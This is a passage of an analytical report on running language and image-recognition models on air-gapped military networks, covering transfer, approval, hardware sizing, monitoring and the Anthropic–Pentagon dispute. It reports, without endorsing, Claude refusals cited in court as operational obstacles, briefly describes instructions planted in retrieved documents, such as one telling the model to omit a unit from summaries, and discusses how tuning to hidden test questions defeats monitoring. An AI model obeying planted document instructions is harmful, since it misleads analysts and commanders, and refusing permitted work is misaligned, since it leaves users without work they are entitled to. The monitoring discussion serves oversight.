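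| 1.05 trillion weights, one byte each | 1.05 TB | 2 hours 20 minutes | 23 hours 20 minutes |

These times leave out overhead, such as the extra data that a diode needs. Hashing the larger model takes another 35 minutes if the computer reads 500 megabytes per second. Even if staff sent the whole file twice on the slower line and hashed it three times, the machines would finish in just over two days.

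Approval takes far longer than the transfer. An initial authority to operate takes six months to three years, according to a playbook from the Advanced Technology Academic Research Center reported by FedTech (2025). The delay sometimes costs more than $1.5 million per system. Six months is about 4,400 hours, so the slow transfer of the larger model would add about half a per cent. Many parts of the Pentagon call this approval the longest step in developing and deploying software, according to a guide from its chief information officer (DoD CIO). These figures are for the first approval of a whole system, and replacing a model in an approved system should be quicker.

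Deploying a model can take months even with no air gap to cross. DefenseScoop reported on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and the service went live 203 days later, on 31 August. In mid-June OpenAI still expected a debut in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026). Approval followed months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). A former defence official said that such testing involves DISA and the National Security Agency (Military Times, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). Contracts and engineering may account for part of the 203 days, but little of that time can have been spent moving the files.

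A continuous authority to operate is one of several ways the Pentagon can shorten the wait. It lets a team that constantly monitors its risks field updates faster. The DoD CIO says it requires a higher security standard than an ordinary authority to operate. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the team has to monitor its security controls continuously, defend the system actively and build its software in an approved way with a secure supply chain. The system must already have an ordinary authorisation, so the arrangement speeds up later updates but not the first approval. It could work at the headquarters if the authorising official can see the monitoring data on the same Secret network. It suits a device at the tactical edge less well, because the device may be out of contact for weeks.

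Reciprocity, where one official accepts evidence that another site has already produced, could save more time. The September instruction tells authorising officials to accept standard machine-readable evidence and avoid repeating assessments. A headquarters that uses the same platform and model as another site could then concentrate on what differs, such as its own users, files and connections. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon is also trying out AI agents for some of the paperwork. The agents would help write the evidence, but an assessor still has to check that it is true.

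### The aim of 30 days

In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its chief digital and AI office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models ready for use within 30 days of public release. Meeting this deadline is also a primary criterion for buying future models. The memo makes no exception for classified networks and calls for GenAI.mil to offer models at all classification levels.

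The secretary argued that the department cannot rely on models that are months or years old. He listed authorities to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend).

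It is hard to tell whether the Pentagon meets the aim on its classified networks. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026), but an agreement does not show when a particular model went into service.

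Accounts conflict on whether GenAI.mil handles classified work. Edwards relays a report that the platform already hosted several companies' products at Levels 6 and 7 by July, but the same article quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as still "looking at" higher classification levels. At the end of August, Military Times described GenAI.mil as a Level 5 platform for unclassified work and classified AI as a separate effort. The report Edwards relays may reflect a mix-up between the platform and the agreements of 1 May.

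The best public evidence comes from commercial products for isolated networks, and it suggests that 30 days is ambitious. Gemini 3.5 Flash took about five months to reach Google's air-gapped customers, and GPT-4 took about 14 months to reach the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon may have faster private arrangements.

For the headquarters, a schedule might allow two days to obtain and check the files, ten for staging, two for crossing the gap and ten for the official's decision. That leaves six days to repeat steps. The schedule could work only if the platform already had its authority to operate, the official had agreed in advance how to review a new model, and the developer handed over the weights on the day it released the model publicly.

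A longer approval would not necessarily find a backdoor, since most of the evidence concerns security controls, not the model's training. But after a few months of public use, a model's many civilian users will have found faults that a small staging trial would miss. The headquarters has to weigh this benefit of waiting against how far its old model has fallen behind.

### Security patches and reference data

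A security patch follows the same route as a model. It is usually much smaller, so nearly all the delay comes from checks and approval; at 100 megabits per second, a 500-megabyte patch crosses in 40 seconds. Meanwhile, the vendor has publicly announced the weakness, so attackers can learn of it too. Under US defence acquisition rules, a software programme delivers new capabilities at least once a year but may release security fixes outside that cycle, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Software Acquisition*. An isolated site needs a similar way to speed up security fixes. The official can agree in advance that signed patches from named vendors may be installed after a short staging trial, as long as staff can undo them.

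The September instruction also requires vendors to report critical weaknesses, and any that attackers are already exploiting, by a deadline. Someone outside the enclave has to read these reports every day and get the fixes to the people inside. If nobody has that job, missed fixes can go unnoticed, because the scanner inside checks the software against its own list of known weaknesses, and a list that is months old lacks the recent ones. The list therefore has to cross the gap as often as the patches do. After any patch to the software that runs the model, staff should repeat the fixed questions from the staging trial, because the patch may change the answers.

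The documents that the language model consults become outdated faster than the model, and new ones may have to come in every day. Content filters work better on documents than on weights because they can scan the text, but they cannot verify that a report is true. They may also miss an instruction written for the model, such as one to leave a certain unit out of every summary. A language model may follow that instruction even though a human reader would find it odd. An analyst might notice when a summary omits something that is plainly in the original. If staff have recorded where each document came from and when it arrived, they can remove a suspect document along with anything else from the same source.

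The search index needs its own rollback copy. Many search tools use a separate small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers. If an update replaces that model, the stored numbers no longer match those the new model produces, and searches return irrelevant passages until staff rebuild the index. At 500 passages a second, rebuilding an index of 10 million passages takes about five and a half hours. The headquarters should rebuild the index at a quiet time and keep the old one until it is sure it will not return to the old version.

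## Sizing the hardware and counting the loss of capability

The headquarters chose a server room on condition that it has enough hardware for 50 people to use the language model at once. Memory is usually the limit. Graphics processors, the chips that do most AI calculations, need the model's weights in their own fast memory to answer at a useful speed. They also need working memory for each user waiting for an answer.

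### Memory for the weights

The memory needed for a model's weights, also called parameters, is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. A byte is eight bits, so each weight takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one byte at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit.

Mistral Large 4, a French open-weight model, has 1.05 trillion weights, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*. Stored at 8 bits each, they need 1,050 GB of memory. A common server has eight NVIDIA H200 processors with 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in all. That leaves 78 GB, less than 10 GB per processor, and the program that runs the model needs much of that for its own calculations. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists an eight-processor server with over 1 TB of memory as a requirement. Buyers should be careful with requirements like this, because a server can meet them and still have almost no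 memory left to handle users' requests.

At 4 bits the weights should need 525 GB, but *Mistral Large 4*, an article by Lautier on a French technology site, gives the actual file size as about 610 GB. Compressed files are usually larger than the simple calculation suggests because they also contain scaling factors and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Planners should therefore use the actual file size, which leaves 518 GB on the same server.

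Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", which means its weights are divided into many groups and each token passes through a few of them. Only 49 billion weights are active for any one token. This makes the model faster but saves no memory, because the next token may use different groups.

### Memory for each user

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Recalculating those every time would be slow, so the program stores the intermediate results in a key-value cache. Each user needs a separate cache, and its size in bytes is:

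2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

- The 2 is for the two lists of numbers that the program stores for each token. The key helps it calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information that the token contributes.
- Layers are the successive stages of the calculation. Each has its own keys and values.
- Key-value heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, which capture different relationships between tokens.
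- Head size is how many numbers there are in one key or one value.
- Bytes per number is usually two, or one if the program compresses the cache.
- Tokens means everything in the conversation so far, including the question, any documents added by a search, and the answer.

*Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (Anwar, de Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small model, which makes the sum easy to follow. The model has 12 layers and 12 heads, and represents each token as 768 numbers, so the head size is 64. At two bytes per number, a token takes 2 × 12 × 12 × 64 × 2 = 36,864 bytes, and the model's maximum of 256 tokens takes 9.4 MB.

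The calculation for a large model starts the same way. Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, has 675 billion weights. ApX, a website that collects model specifications, lists 61 layers, 128 key-value heads and a head size of 128. The formula gives 2 × 61 × 128 × 128 × 2, or about 4 MB per token. A user with 32,000 tokens, roughly 24,000 words of reports and conversation, would need 128 GB of memory. Fifty such users would need 6,400 GB, or nearly six servers, in addition to the memory for the weights.

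The model almost certainly needs far less memory. ApX also lists a "KV latent dimension" of 512, which suggests it compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one list of 512 numbers per layer. Models of this type normally store another 64 numbers for the token's position. If Large 3 does the same, each token takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, about one fifty-seventh of the first result. Anyone who uses the standard formula to size hardware for such a model will buy far too much.

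### Fifty users on one server

With the smaller cache, Large 3 and 50 users fit on one server of eight H200s:

| Item | Memory |
|---|---|
| Eight processors at 141 GB | 1,128 GB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 675 GB |
| Working space for the program (assumed 10 per cent) | 113 GB |
| Cache for 50 users with 32,000 tokens each | 112 GB |
| Left over | 228 GB |

This works only if the software spreads the users' caches across the eight processors. A simpler and common set-up splits each layer's weights eight ways, but if the cache is compressed, every processor then keeps a full copy of every user's cache. Each processor has about 42 GB free for caches, enough for roughly 600,000 tokens. That allows 12,000 tokens for each of the 50 users, or 32,000 each for only 18 of them. Engineers should check how the software distributes the caches before they request a second server to add capacity.

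Long documents can also use more memory than planned. The *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide* for vLLM, a free program that serves models to many users, confirms that the 8-bit version runs on one such server with up to 256,000 tokens of context. But that limit is for one conversation. A conversation that long takes about 18 GB, so 50 would need about 920 GB. Mistral AI gives a limit of one million tokens for Large 4. If its cache is like its predecessor's, one user who reached the limit would take up 70 GB, nearly all the memory that the 8-bit version leaves free on the server. Administrators therefore need to set a lower limit for each user and make long jobs wait until a quiet period.

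Before buying, staff should simulate 50 users on a similar machine, with documents of realistic length, and measure how long the slowest answers take, because the memory calculation does not show how fast the system will answer.

### Spares, power and cooling

Each processor in the server holds part of the model, so if one fails, the whole model stops. The best spare is therefore a second complete server. The two can normally share the work, and either can serve all 50 users alone if the other fails. Staff can also load a new version on one server while the other keeps running the old one.

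Suppose each of two servers is down for 2 per cent of the year, or about a week. If they fail independently, both will be down at once for 0.04 per cent of the year, or about three and a half hours. A shared power supply or cooling unit would make that figure much higher, so each server should have its own. Staff also need spare fans, drives, power supplies and network cards on site, since a delivery to a secure building can take weeks. They cannot return a failed drive that held Secret data to the manufacturer, so the warranty should cover a replacement without a return.

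A server of this kind draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. Two of them, plus perhaps 5 kilowatts for storage, networking and the image-recognition system, draw 25 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. If cooling adds 40 per cent, the total is 35 kilowatts, or 840 kilowatt-hours a day. A diesel generator that burns 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour would need about 250 litres a day. These figures are rough, but a headquarters that must work on its own for several days has to plan for fuel as well as servers. If the cooling fails, the room can overheat within minutes, so staff should decide in advance what to switch off first.

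The image-recognition system needs much less memory than the language model. It should have its own processor, so that a rush of questions to the language model cannot delay image processing.

### What compression and smaller models lose

Compression rounds the model's weights. An 8-bit number can have 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, though small groups of weights share a scaling factor that reduces the rounding error. The loss of capability is often slight on short texts and greater on long ones. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* describes the 4-bit version as performing similarly to the 8-bit version, but reports a drop beyond 64,000 tokens and a small loss on image tests with one type of processor. vLLM recommends the 8-bit weights for further training because they can be more precise.

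These observations come mainly from the company that made the model. A force can check them by giving both versions the same questions about its own documents. At 32,000 tokens per user, the headquarters stays within the range where the 4-bit version should do well, but an analyst who loads a whole year's reports at once exceeds that range.

Stronger compression is risky. Lautier reports that other developers have compressed Large 4 to between 302 and 378 GB at 2 bits, and to 233 GB at 1 bit, with no public measurement of what the model loses. A model that has lost accuracy can still write fluently, so users may not notice the loss.

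A force can instead choose a smaller model. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion weights, of which 6.5 billion are active for each token, and vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* gives a recipe for running it on two processors. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 119 GB of the 282 GB of memory on two H200s. But a model can be too small, or be trained on too little text. Anwar and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on a single textbook about Canadian reactors, using one processor. It picked up some specialist vocabulary, but its sentences were sometimes incoherent. A force with little hardware will generally do better with a small general model that can search the force's own documents.

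### A laptop against four analysts

The Brazilian Air Force has tried that approach. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system that runs entirely offline and helps image analysts use a manual for identifying radars, antennas and command posts. For each question, it finds the 20 passages of the manual that seem closest in meaning, reranks them with a slower, more precise model, and passes at most five to the language model.

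In the pilot, four analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions on radio waves and antennas, with the manual available. The researchers gave the same questions to three small open-weight models on a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory. They ran each model twice, once with a short justification for every answer and once with only the letter.

| Who or what answered | Correct out of 10 | Total time |
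|---|---|---|
| Three analysts | 10 each | 23 to 42 minutes |
| Fourth analyst | 8 | 15 minutes |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights, answer only | 8 | 7.1 minutes |
| Qwen2.5, with justification | 8 | 20.3 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion weights, answer only | 8 | 23.7 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1, with justification | 8 | 38 minutes |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, answer only | 7 | 0.5 minutes |
| Llama 3.1, with justification | 5 | 7.4 minutes |

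Dantas and colleagues write that the system matched the human score, but it matched only the lowest of the four human scores. Its time of 7.1 minutes is for answers without justifications, which the researchers consider essential for checking its work. With justifications, it took longer than the fastest analyst.

The results are more useful as evidence about memory than about accuracy. The two larger models did not fit in the graphics processor's memory, so the laptop had to keep moving weights in and out of its slower main memory. Llama fitted and answered in about three seconds per question, against 43 for Qwen2.5, but it got more answers wrong. With ten questions, though, one lucky guess moves a score by ten percentage points. The researchers also changed the randomness setting along with the instructions, so Llama's improvement from five to seven correct answers may mean little.

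The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the mental demand at 6 out of 7. No analyst used the system in the pilot, so the researchers have not yet tested whether it makes that job easier or the reports better. The test also did not measure how well the system interprets pictures, although it is designed to accept them. The pilot shows that a laptop can look things up in a manual with fair accuracy, at least for questions with about four fixed answers.

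### Working with documents

Most of the headquarters' 200 analysts will use the language model for reports and files. Maiya (2025), in *Generative AI for FFRDCs*, describes a free toolkit for such work. It comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs federally funded research centres that advise the US government. The toolkit can use models on local machines or in the cloud. Maiya gives four examples, all with public documents:

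- summarising a defence budget law by technology
- sorting free-text replies to a government consultation
- finding which procurement rules derive from statutes
- searching records of research grants for new trends

Maiya writes that a language model can cut the time needed to sort consultation replies from weeks to minutes. But he gives no accuracy figures, so readers cannot tell how many replies the model puts in the wrong category. He also reports no trial with users and no run on a classified network. The sample code downloads the toolkit, a model and a document from the internet, so an isolated site would first have to bring all three across the air gap.

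In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) of Tampere University in Finland questioned Microsoft's Copilot about military uses of language models and judged its answers. They also tried it on a few tasks. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well, and turned thousands of lines of dialogue from a drone operation into a coherent incident report. But it gave different answers on different days, cited sources that did not contain the information, and agreed that language models suited almost any task until the researchers pressed it.

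Copilot is a cloud service, so this was not a test of offline use. Johansson and Riihonen also included no military users and did not measure accuracy. They conclude that language models need cloud-scale computing and cannot run locally, but the Brazilian laptop is a counterexample, at least for small models. In their review of Microsoft's cloud services, they also report that several simpler language tools, such as ones that extract key phrases or detect personal data, can run on a disconnected server. For a narrow job, one of these may do as well as a large language model and need much less hardware.

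### How far behind the model will be

Hardware and compression determine the model's quality on the first day, and it then falls behind newer models. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by four months and approval takes nine months, which is within the range for a first authority to operate, the headquarters starts with a model 13 months behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, which amounts to 15 to 16 points over thirteen months. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a difference of 17 points.

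| Situation | Months behind | Index points behind |
|---|---|---|
| Approval takes one month | 5 | About 6 |
| Approval takes nine months | 13 | 15 to 16 |
| The same model after a year in service | 25 | 29 to 31 |

If the headquarters replaces its model every year, it will be 19 months behind on average. Faster approval would help more than waiting for open-weight models to catch up, because approval accounts for nine of the first 13 months.

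The four-month lag is an assumption, and the actual lag varies with the task and the model a force is willing to use. On programming, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports a blind comparison in which graders preferred the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78 per cent of prompts, but preferred Large 4 to the three other open-weight models tested.

A nine-month approval can use up most of a model's commercial life. Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025 and deprecated it on 31 October 2026, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025). A headquarters that started its approval on the release date would have had the model in service for about two months before Mistral began directing customers to Large 4. The weights still work after that, but the site can expect decreasing support for them.

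### When an old model is good enough

A model's age matters most for work where newer models are improving quickly and a wrong or missing answer has serious consequences. Writing software is the clearest case. Mistral reports that three more weeks of training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of multi-step command-line work, from 28 to 41 per cent. Finding weaknesses in the force's own software is similar, because an attacker on the internet can use this month's model while the defenders use last year's. Where the code is not secret, the headquarters should consider using a current model on an unclassified network for these jobs.

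A model's age matters less for summarising, translating routine messages and finding passages in files. Copilot summarised well for Johansson and Riihonen while running on GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in October 2023. The Brazilian pilot also used models from 2024 and early 2025. In these tasks, most of the facts come from the documents, so a current search index can matter more than a current model.

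Users also know an old model's faults, an advantage that benchmark scores do not measure. After a year, analysts may have learned that it confuses two units with similar names or drops the last item from long lists, and they check for that. A new model may make fewer mistakes, but analysts will not yet know where to look for them. An isolated copy stays the same until someone replaces it, whereas a cloud provider can change its model overnight. If a monthly report compares one period with the next, readers could mistake a change of model for a change in the enemy's behaviour.

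The case for keeping the same model is strongest for the image-recognition system, because its errors can lead to an attack on the wrong people. Officers who know that it mistakes a certain farm vehicle for a rocket launcher can reject recommendations based on that error. A better average score would not justify replacing the model if the new version made unfamiliar mistakes. But once the enemy repaints its launchers or starts to use a new type, the officers' knowledge of the old model helps little, and new weights are worth the risk.

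## Monitoring the system when its developer cannot see it

Analysts can allow for a model's faults only if somebody notices and records them. When a model runs as a connected service, the developer does much of this work through telemetry. The invented headquarters sends out no telemetry, so its own staff must do this work. They are also the only people who can see whether the force follows the developer's terms of use. Those terms caused a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

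### What the developer normally does

| Job | Over a connection | Inside the air gap | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting misuse | The developer's software scans requests and may block them | A reviewer reads the local logs | The reviewer works for the force that uses the model |
| Patching weaknesses | The developer repairs its own servers | One engineer brings in the fix and another installs it | Fixes arrive days or weeks later |
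| Noticing rare faults | The developer compares reports from many customers | An incident desk passes reports to a central office | Staff have far fewer answers to compare |
| Withdrawing a bad version | The developer moves all customers back to the old version | The duty officer restores the stored copy | Each site has to hear of the problem and act separately |

The developer's ability to notice rare faults is the hardest to replace. Suppose each of the 200 analysts asks 40 questions a day, 8,000 in all, and the model garbles a date in one answer out of 20,000. The fault will appear at the headquarters about once every two and a half days, usually to a different analyst, so nobody will see a pattern. A developer that handles ten million answers a day would see it 500 times in that day. A central office can make up part of the difference by collecting fault reports from every site that runs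 the same model. Sites on the same Secret network as the office can send it reports without crossing an air gap.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the division of monitoring work for Claude Gov, the models Anthropic makes for national security agencies. The commercial version of Claude has software that detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited version of this software, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so they are useful only if someone on the customer's side reads them.

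### Logs and the people who read them

For each question, the server should record the user, the time, the model's hash, the settings, the answer and the documents the search supplied. For the image-recognition system, it should record each recommendation and whether the officer accepted it. A long entry of 32,000 tokens takes up about 128 kilobytes, so even if all 8,000 daily entries were that long, they would fill only about 374 gigabytes a year.

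Reading the logs takes much more work than storing them. At one minute per entry, reading one day's questions would take 133 hours. Reading a random sample of 1 per cent would take 80 minutes, but if an analyst misused the model ten times that day, the sample would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of the ten. The reviewer therefore needs software that scores every entry and puts the most suspicious ones first. A small random sample is still worth reading, because it can reveal what the software misses.

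An administrator who can edit the logs can hide misuse, so the server should immediately send a copy to a second machine that the model's administrators cannot change. The logs also contain the headquarters' most sensitive questions in one place, which makes them a target for spies. A reviewer who reports to the commander can do little if the commander ordered the misuse, so the reviewer should report to someone outside the unit, such as an inspector general or the official who granted the authority to operate.

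### Fixed questions and limits for drift

Every night the server can answer the same 200 questions that staff used in the staging trial. Because the model's weights do not change, its answers should not change. If they do, the cause is something around the model, such as a new driver, an altered setting, a damaged search index or a failing processor. Answers can also vary slightly when the server handles many users at once, because grouping requests changes how numbers are rounded. Staff should therefore run the questions one at a time in a quiet period, which takes 100 minutes at 30 seconds per question.

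The headquarters might have an engineer look into any new wrong answer and restore the old version if ten answers go wrong. It should always compare results with the original ones, not the previous week's. A system that gets one more answer wrong each week would never reach a limit based on weekly change, but after six months it would be getting 26 more answers wrong, or 13 per cent of the set.

The questions stop being a reliable test if engineers adjust the system until it passes them, so some should stay hidden from the people who maintain it. They also become outdated, so a model can answer last year's questions perfectly while failing on a new unit or a new kind of report. Staff can add questions every month, but they need to keep the old ones for comparison.

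People use "drift" to mean either that a model itself degrades or that conditions no longer match its training data. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. But according to unrebutted evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed Claude model is static and cannot degrade on its own. On an isolated network, drift is usually the second problem, for example because the enemy has repainted its vehicles.

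Officers' decisions can warn of this. Suppose they normally reject 100 of the image-recognition system's 1,000 daily recommendations. If each rejection were independent, the standard deviation would be the square root of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 9.5. A limit of three standard deviations would flag any day with fewer than 72 rejections or more than 128. Many rejections may mean that the enemy has a new vehicle or that a camera has changed. Very few may mean that the system has improved or that tired officers have stopped checking. One confusing farmyard can produce dozens of similar errors, so counts will vary more than the formula predicts, and staff should set the limits from several weeks of their own records.

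Rejections cannot be used to count the vehicles that the system failed to mark. Someone should therefore check a random sample of the images in which it found nothing, perhaps 50 a day. If 1 per cent of such images contain a missed vehicle, the checker has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one in a day and a 97 per cent chance in a week. The checker can also miss a well-hidden vehicle, so reports from people on the ground remain valuable.

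### The incident desk and reports to the developer

Analysts need one place to report bad answers at any hour. Staffing a desk around the clock takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. The headquarters has only a few engineers, so its duty officer should take the reports, with a checklist and an engineer on call. The officer also needs written authority to switch off a function or restore the previous version. Otherwise a faulty model may keep running all night because nobody on duty feels authorised to stop it.

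A desk hears only about errors that someone notices. Fluent but wrong summaries often pass unnoticed, and analysts who have relied on one may prefer not to admit it. A report button beside each answer helps, because it can attach the log entry without the analyst filling in a form. The desk can also do harm by switching the system off too readily, so analysts should practise working without the system.

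To get a fault repaired, staff usually have to tell the developer about it. They can try to reproduce it on the staging network with invented text, then write a report with the model's hash, the software version, the settings and the invented example. An official checks the report before it leaves. Sometimes the fault disappears once staff replace the secret details, which leaves them with little to send. The fault itself may also be secret, since an enemy could use a list of vehicles that the system overlooks to avoid detection. In either case, a cleared employee of the developer may have to examine the system on site.

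Even a perfect report does not lead to a quick fix. Claude models, for instance, cannot be updated like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon then tests. In the meantime, the headquarters can warn its users, change its instructions to the model, or stop using the model for the affected task.

### The dispute over Claude

A force can use these local measures to see what its model is doing, but the developer learns nothing from them unless the force chooses to report. The developer has to rely on its contract, which in Anthropic's case held for about a year.

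US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms applied, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

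In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

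The dispute then moved quickly, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts:

- On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
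- On 26 February Amodei refused in public.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label about an hour later, and also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.
- On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice. The same morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, writing that "we are very close here".
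- On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions there. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the label while it considered the case. Its judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

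### Whether Anthropic could reach or switch off the model

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied in court that it has no visibility into a deployed model and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April. In more detailed evidence in California, the company said that once it hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot view prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

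The government had strong reason to contest this evidence but offered nothing against it. By the time of the ruling, it had backed away from its claim of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This makes the evidence stronger than a company's ordinary assurances about its product, but it applies only to models operated by someone other than the developer. A developer whose own staff run the service can usually change or stop it, even on a network with no internet connection.

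On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also ruled that the label was unlawful under the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

The D.C. Circuit decided the other case for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute covers manipulation by "any person", so the judges did not need to find hostile intent. They also did not need to find that Anthropic could reach the model after delivery, because Anthropic's training alone could prevent Claude from doing what the Pentagon wanted. For the majority, the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic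 does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second statute also required malice.

The majority had a point about the technology, because refusals that a developer trains into a model's weights remain when the model crosses an air gap, and no local administrator can simply switch them off. But the evidence that Claude's refusals endangered operations was thin. The court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's objection to a possible operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

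Lin had considered what appear to be the same two incidents and interpreted them differently. The refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the other incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question with a Pentagon contractor, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. The Pentagon can also test each model for refusals before approving it. Tests will miss some refusals, just as they can miss a backdoor, but that is true of every developer's models.

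As of late November 2026, both rulings stand. Lin's injunction blocks the label under the first statute, while the second lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts. Contractors must remove it only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and other federal agencies may still use Anthropic's products. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree to rehear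 the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day and updated on 2 March, claims that the agreement offers stronger protection than Anthropic's contract. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause that Anthropic had refused, but it kept its models in the cloud, where its own safety software checks how people use them.

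| | Claude Gov, early 2026 | OpenAI's agreement, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The terms prohibit lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct such weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | The terms prohibit mass surveillance | The Pentagon may not intentionally use the model for domestic surveillance |
| Who monitors use | The customer | OpenAI, with its own software and cleared staff |
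| Can the developer change the safeguards after delivery? | No | Yes |

The safety software includes classifiers, programs that sort requests by whether they appear to break the rules. OpenAI can update them, and it places engineers with security clearances with the government. The company does not install its models on devices at the tactical edge, where they might control a weapon. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

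OpenAI is right that it can detect more than Anthropic could, but a classifier checks only the request and the answer. If an officer asks for a summary of vehicle movements and another program uses that summary to choose targets, the request may look harmless. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is a good argument for a drone that has lost its link, but a cloud model could still pick the target before launch. Amodei reportedly dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was writing as OpenAI's competitor.

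The wording also leaves OpenAI exposed to changes in policy. The company claims that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies of early 2026, even if they change later. But the contract language OpenAI published dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control has no date, so a lawyer could argue that its requirements change with the policy.

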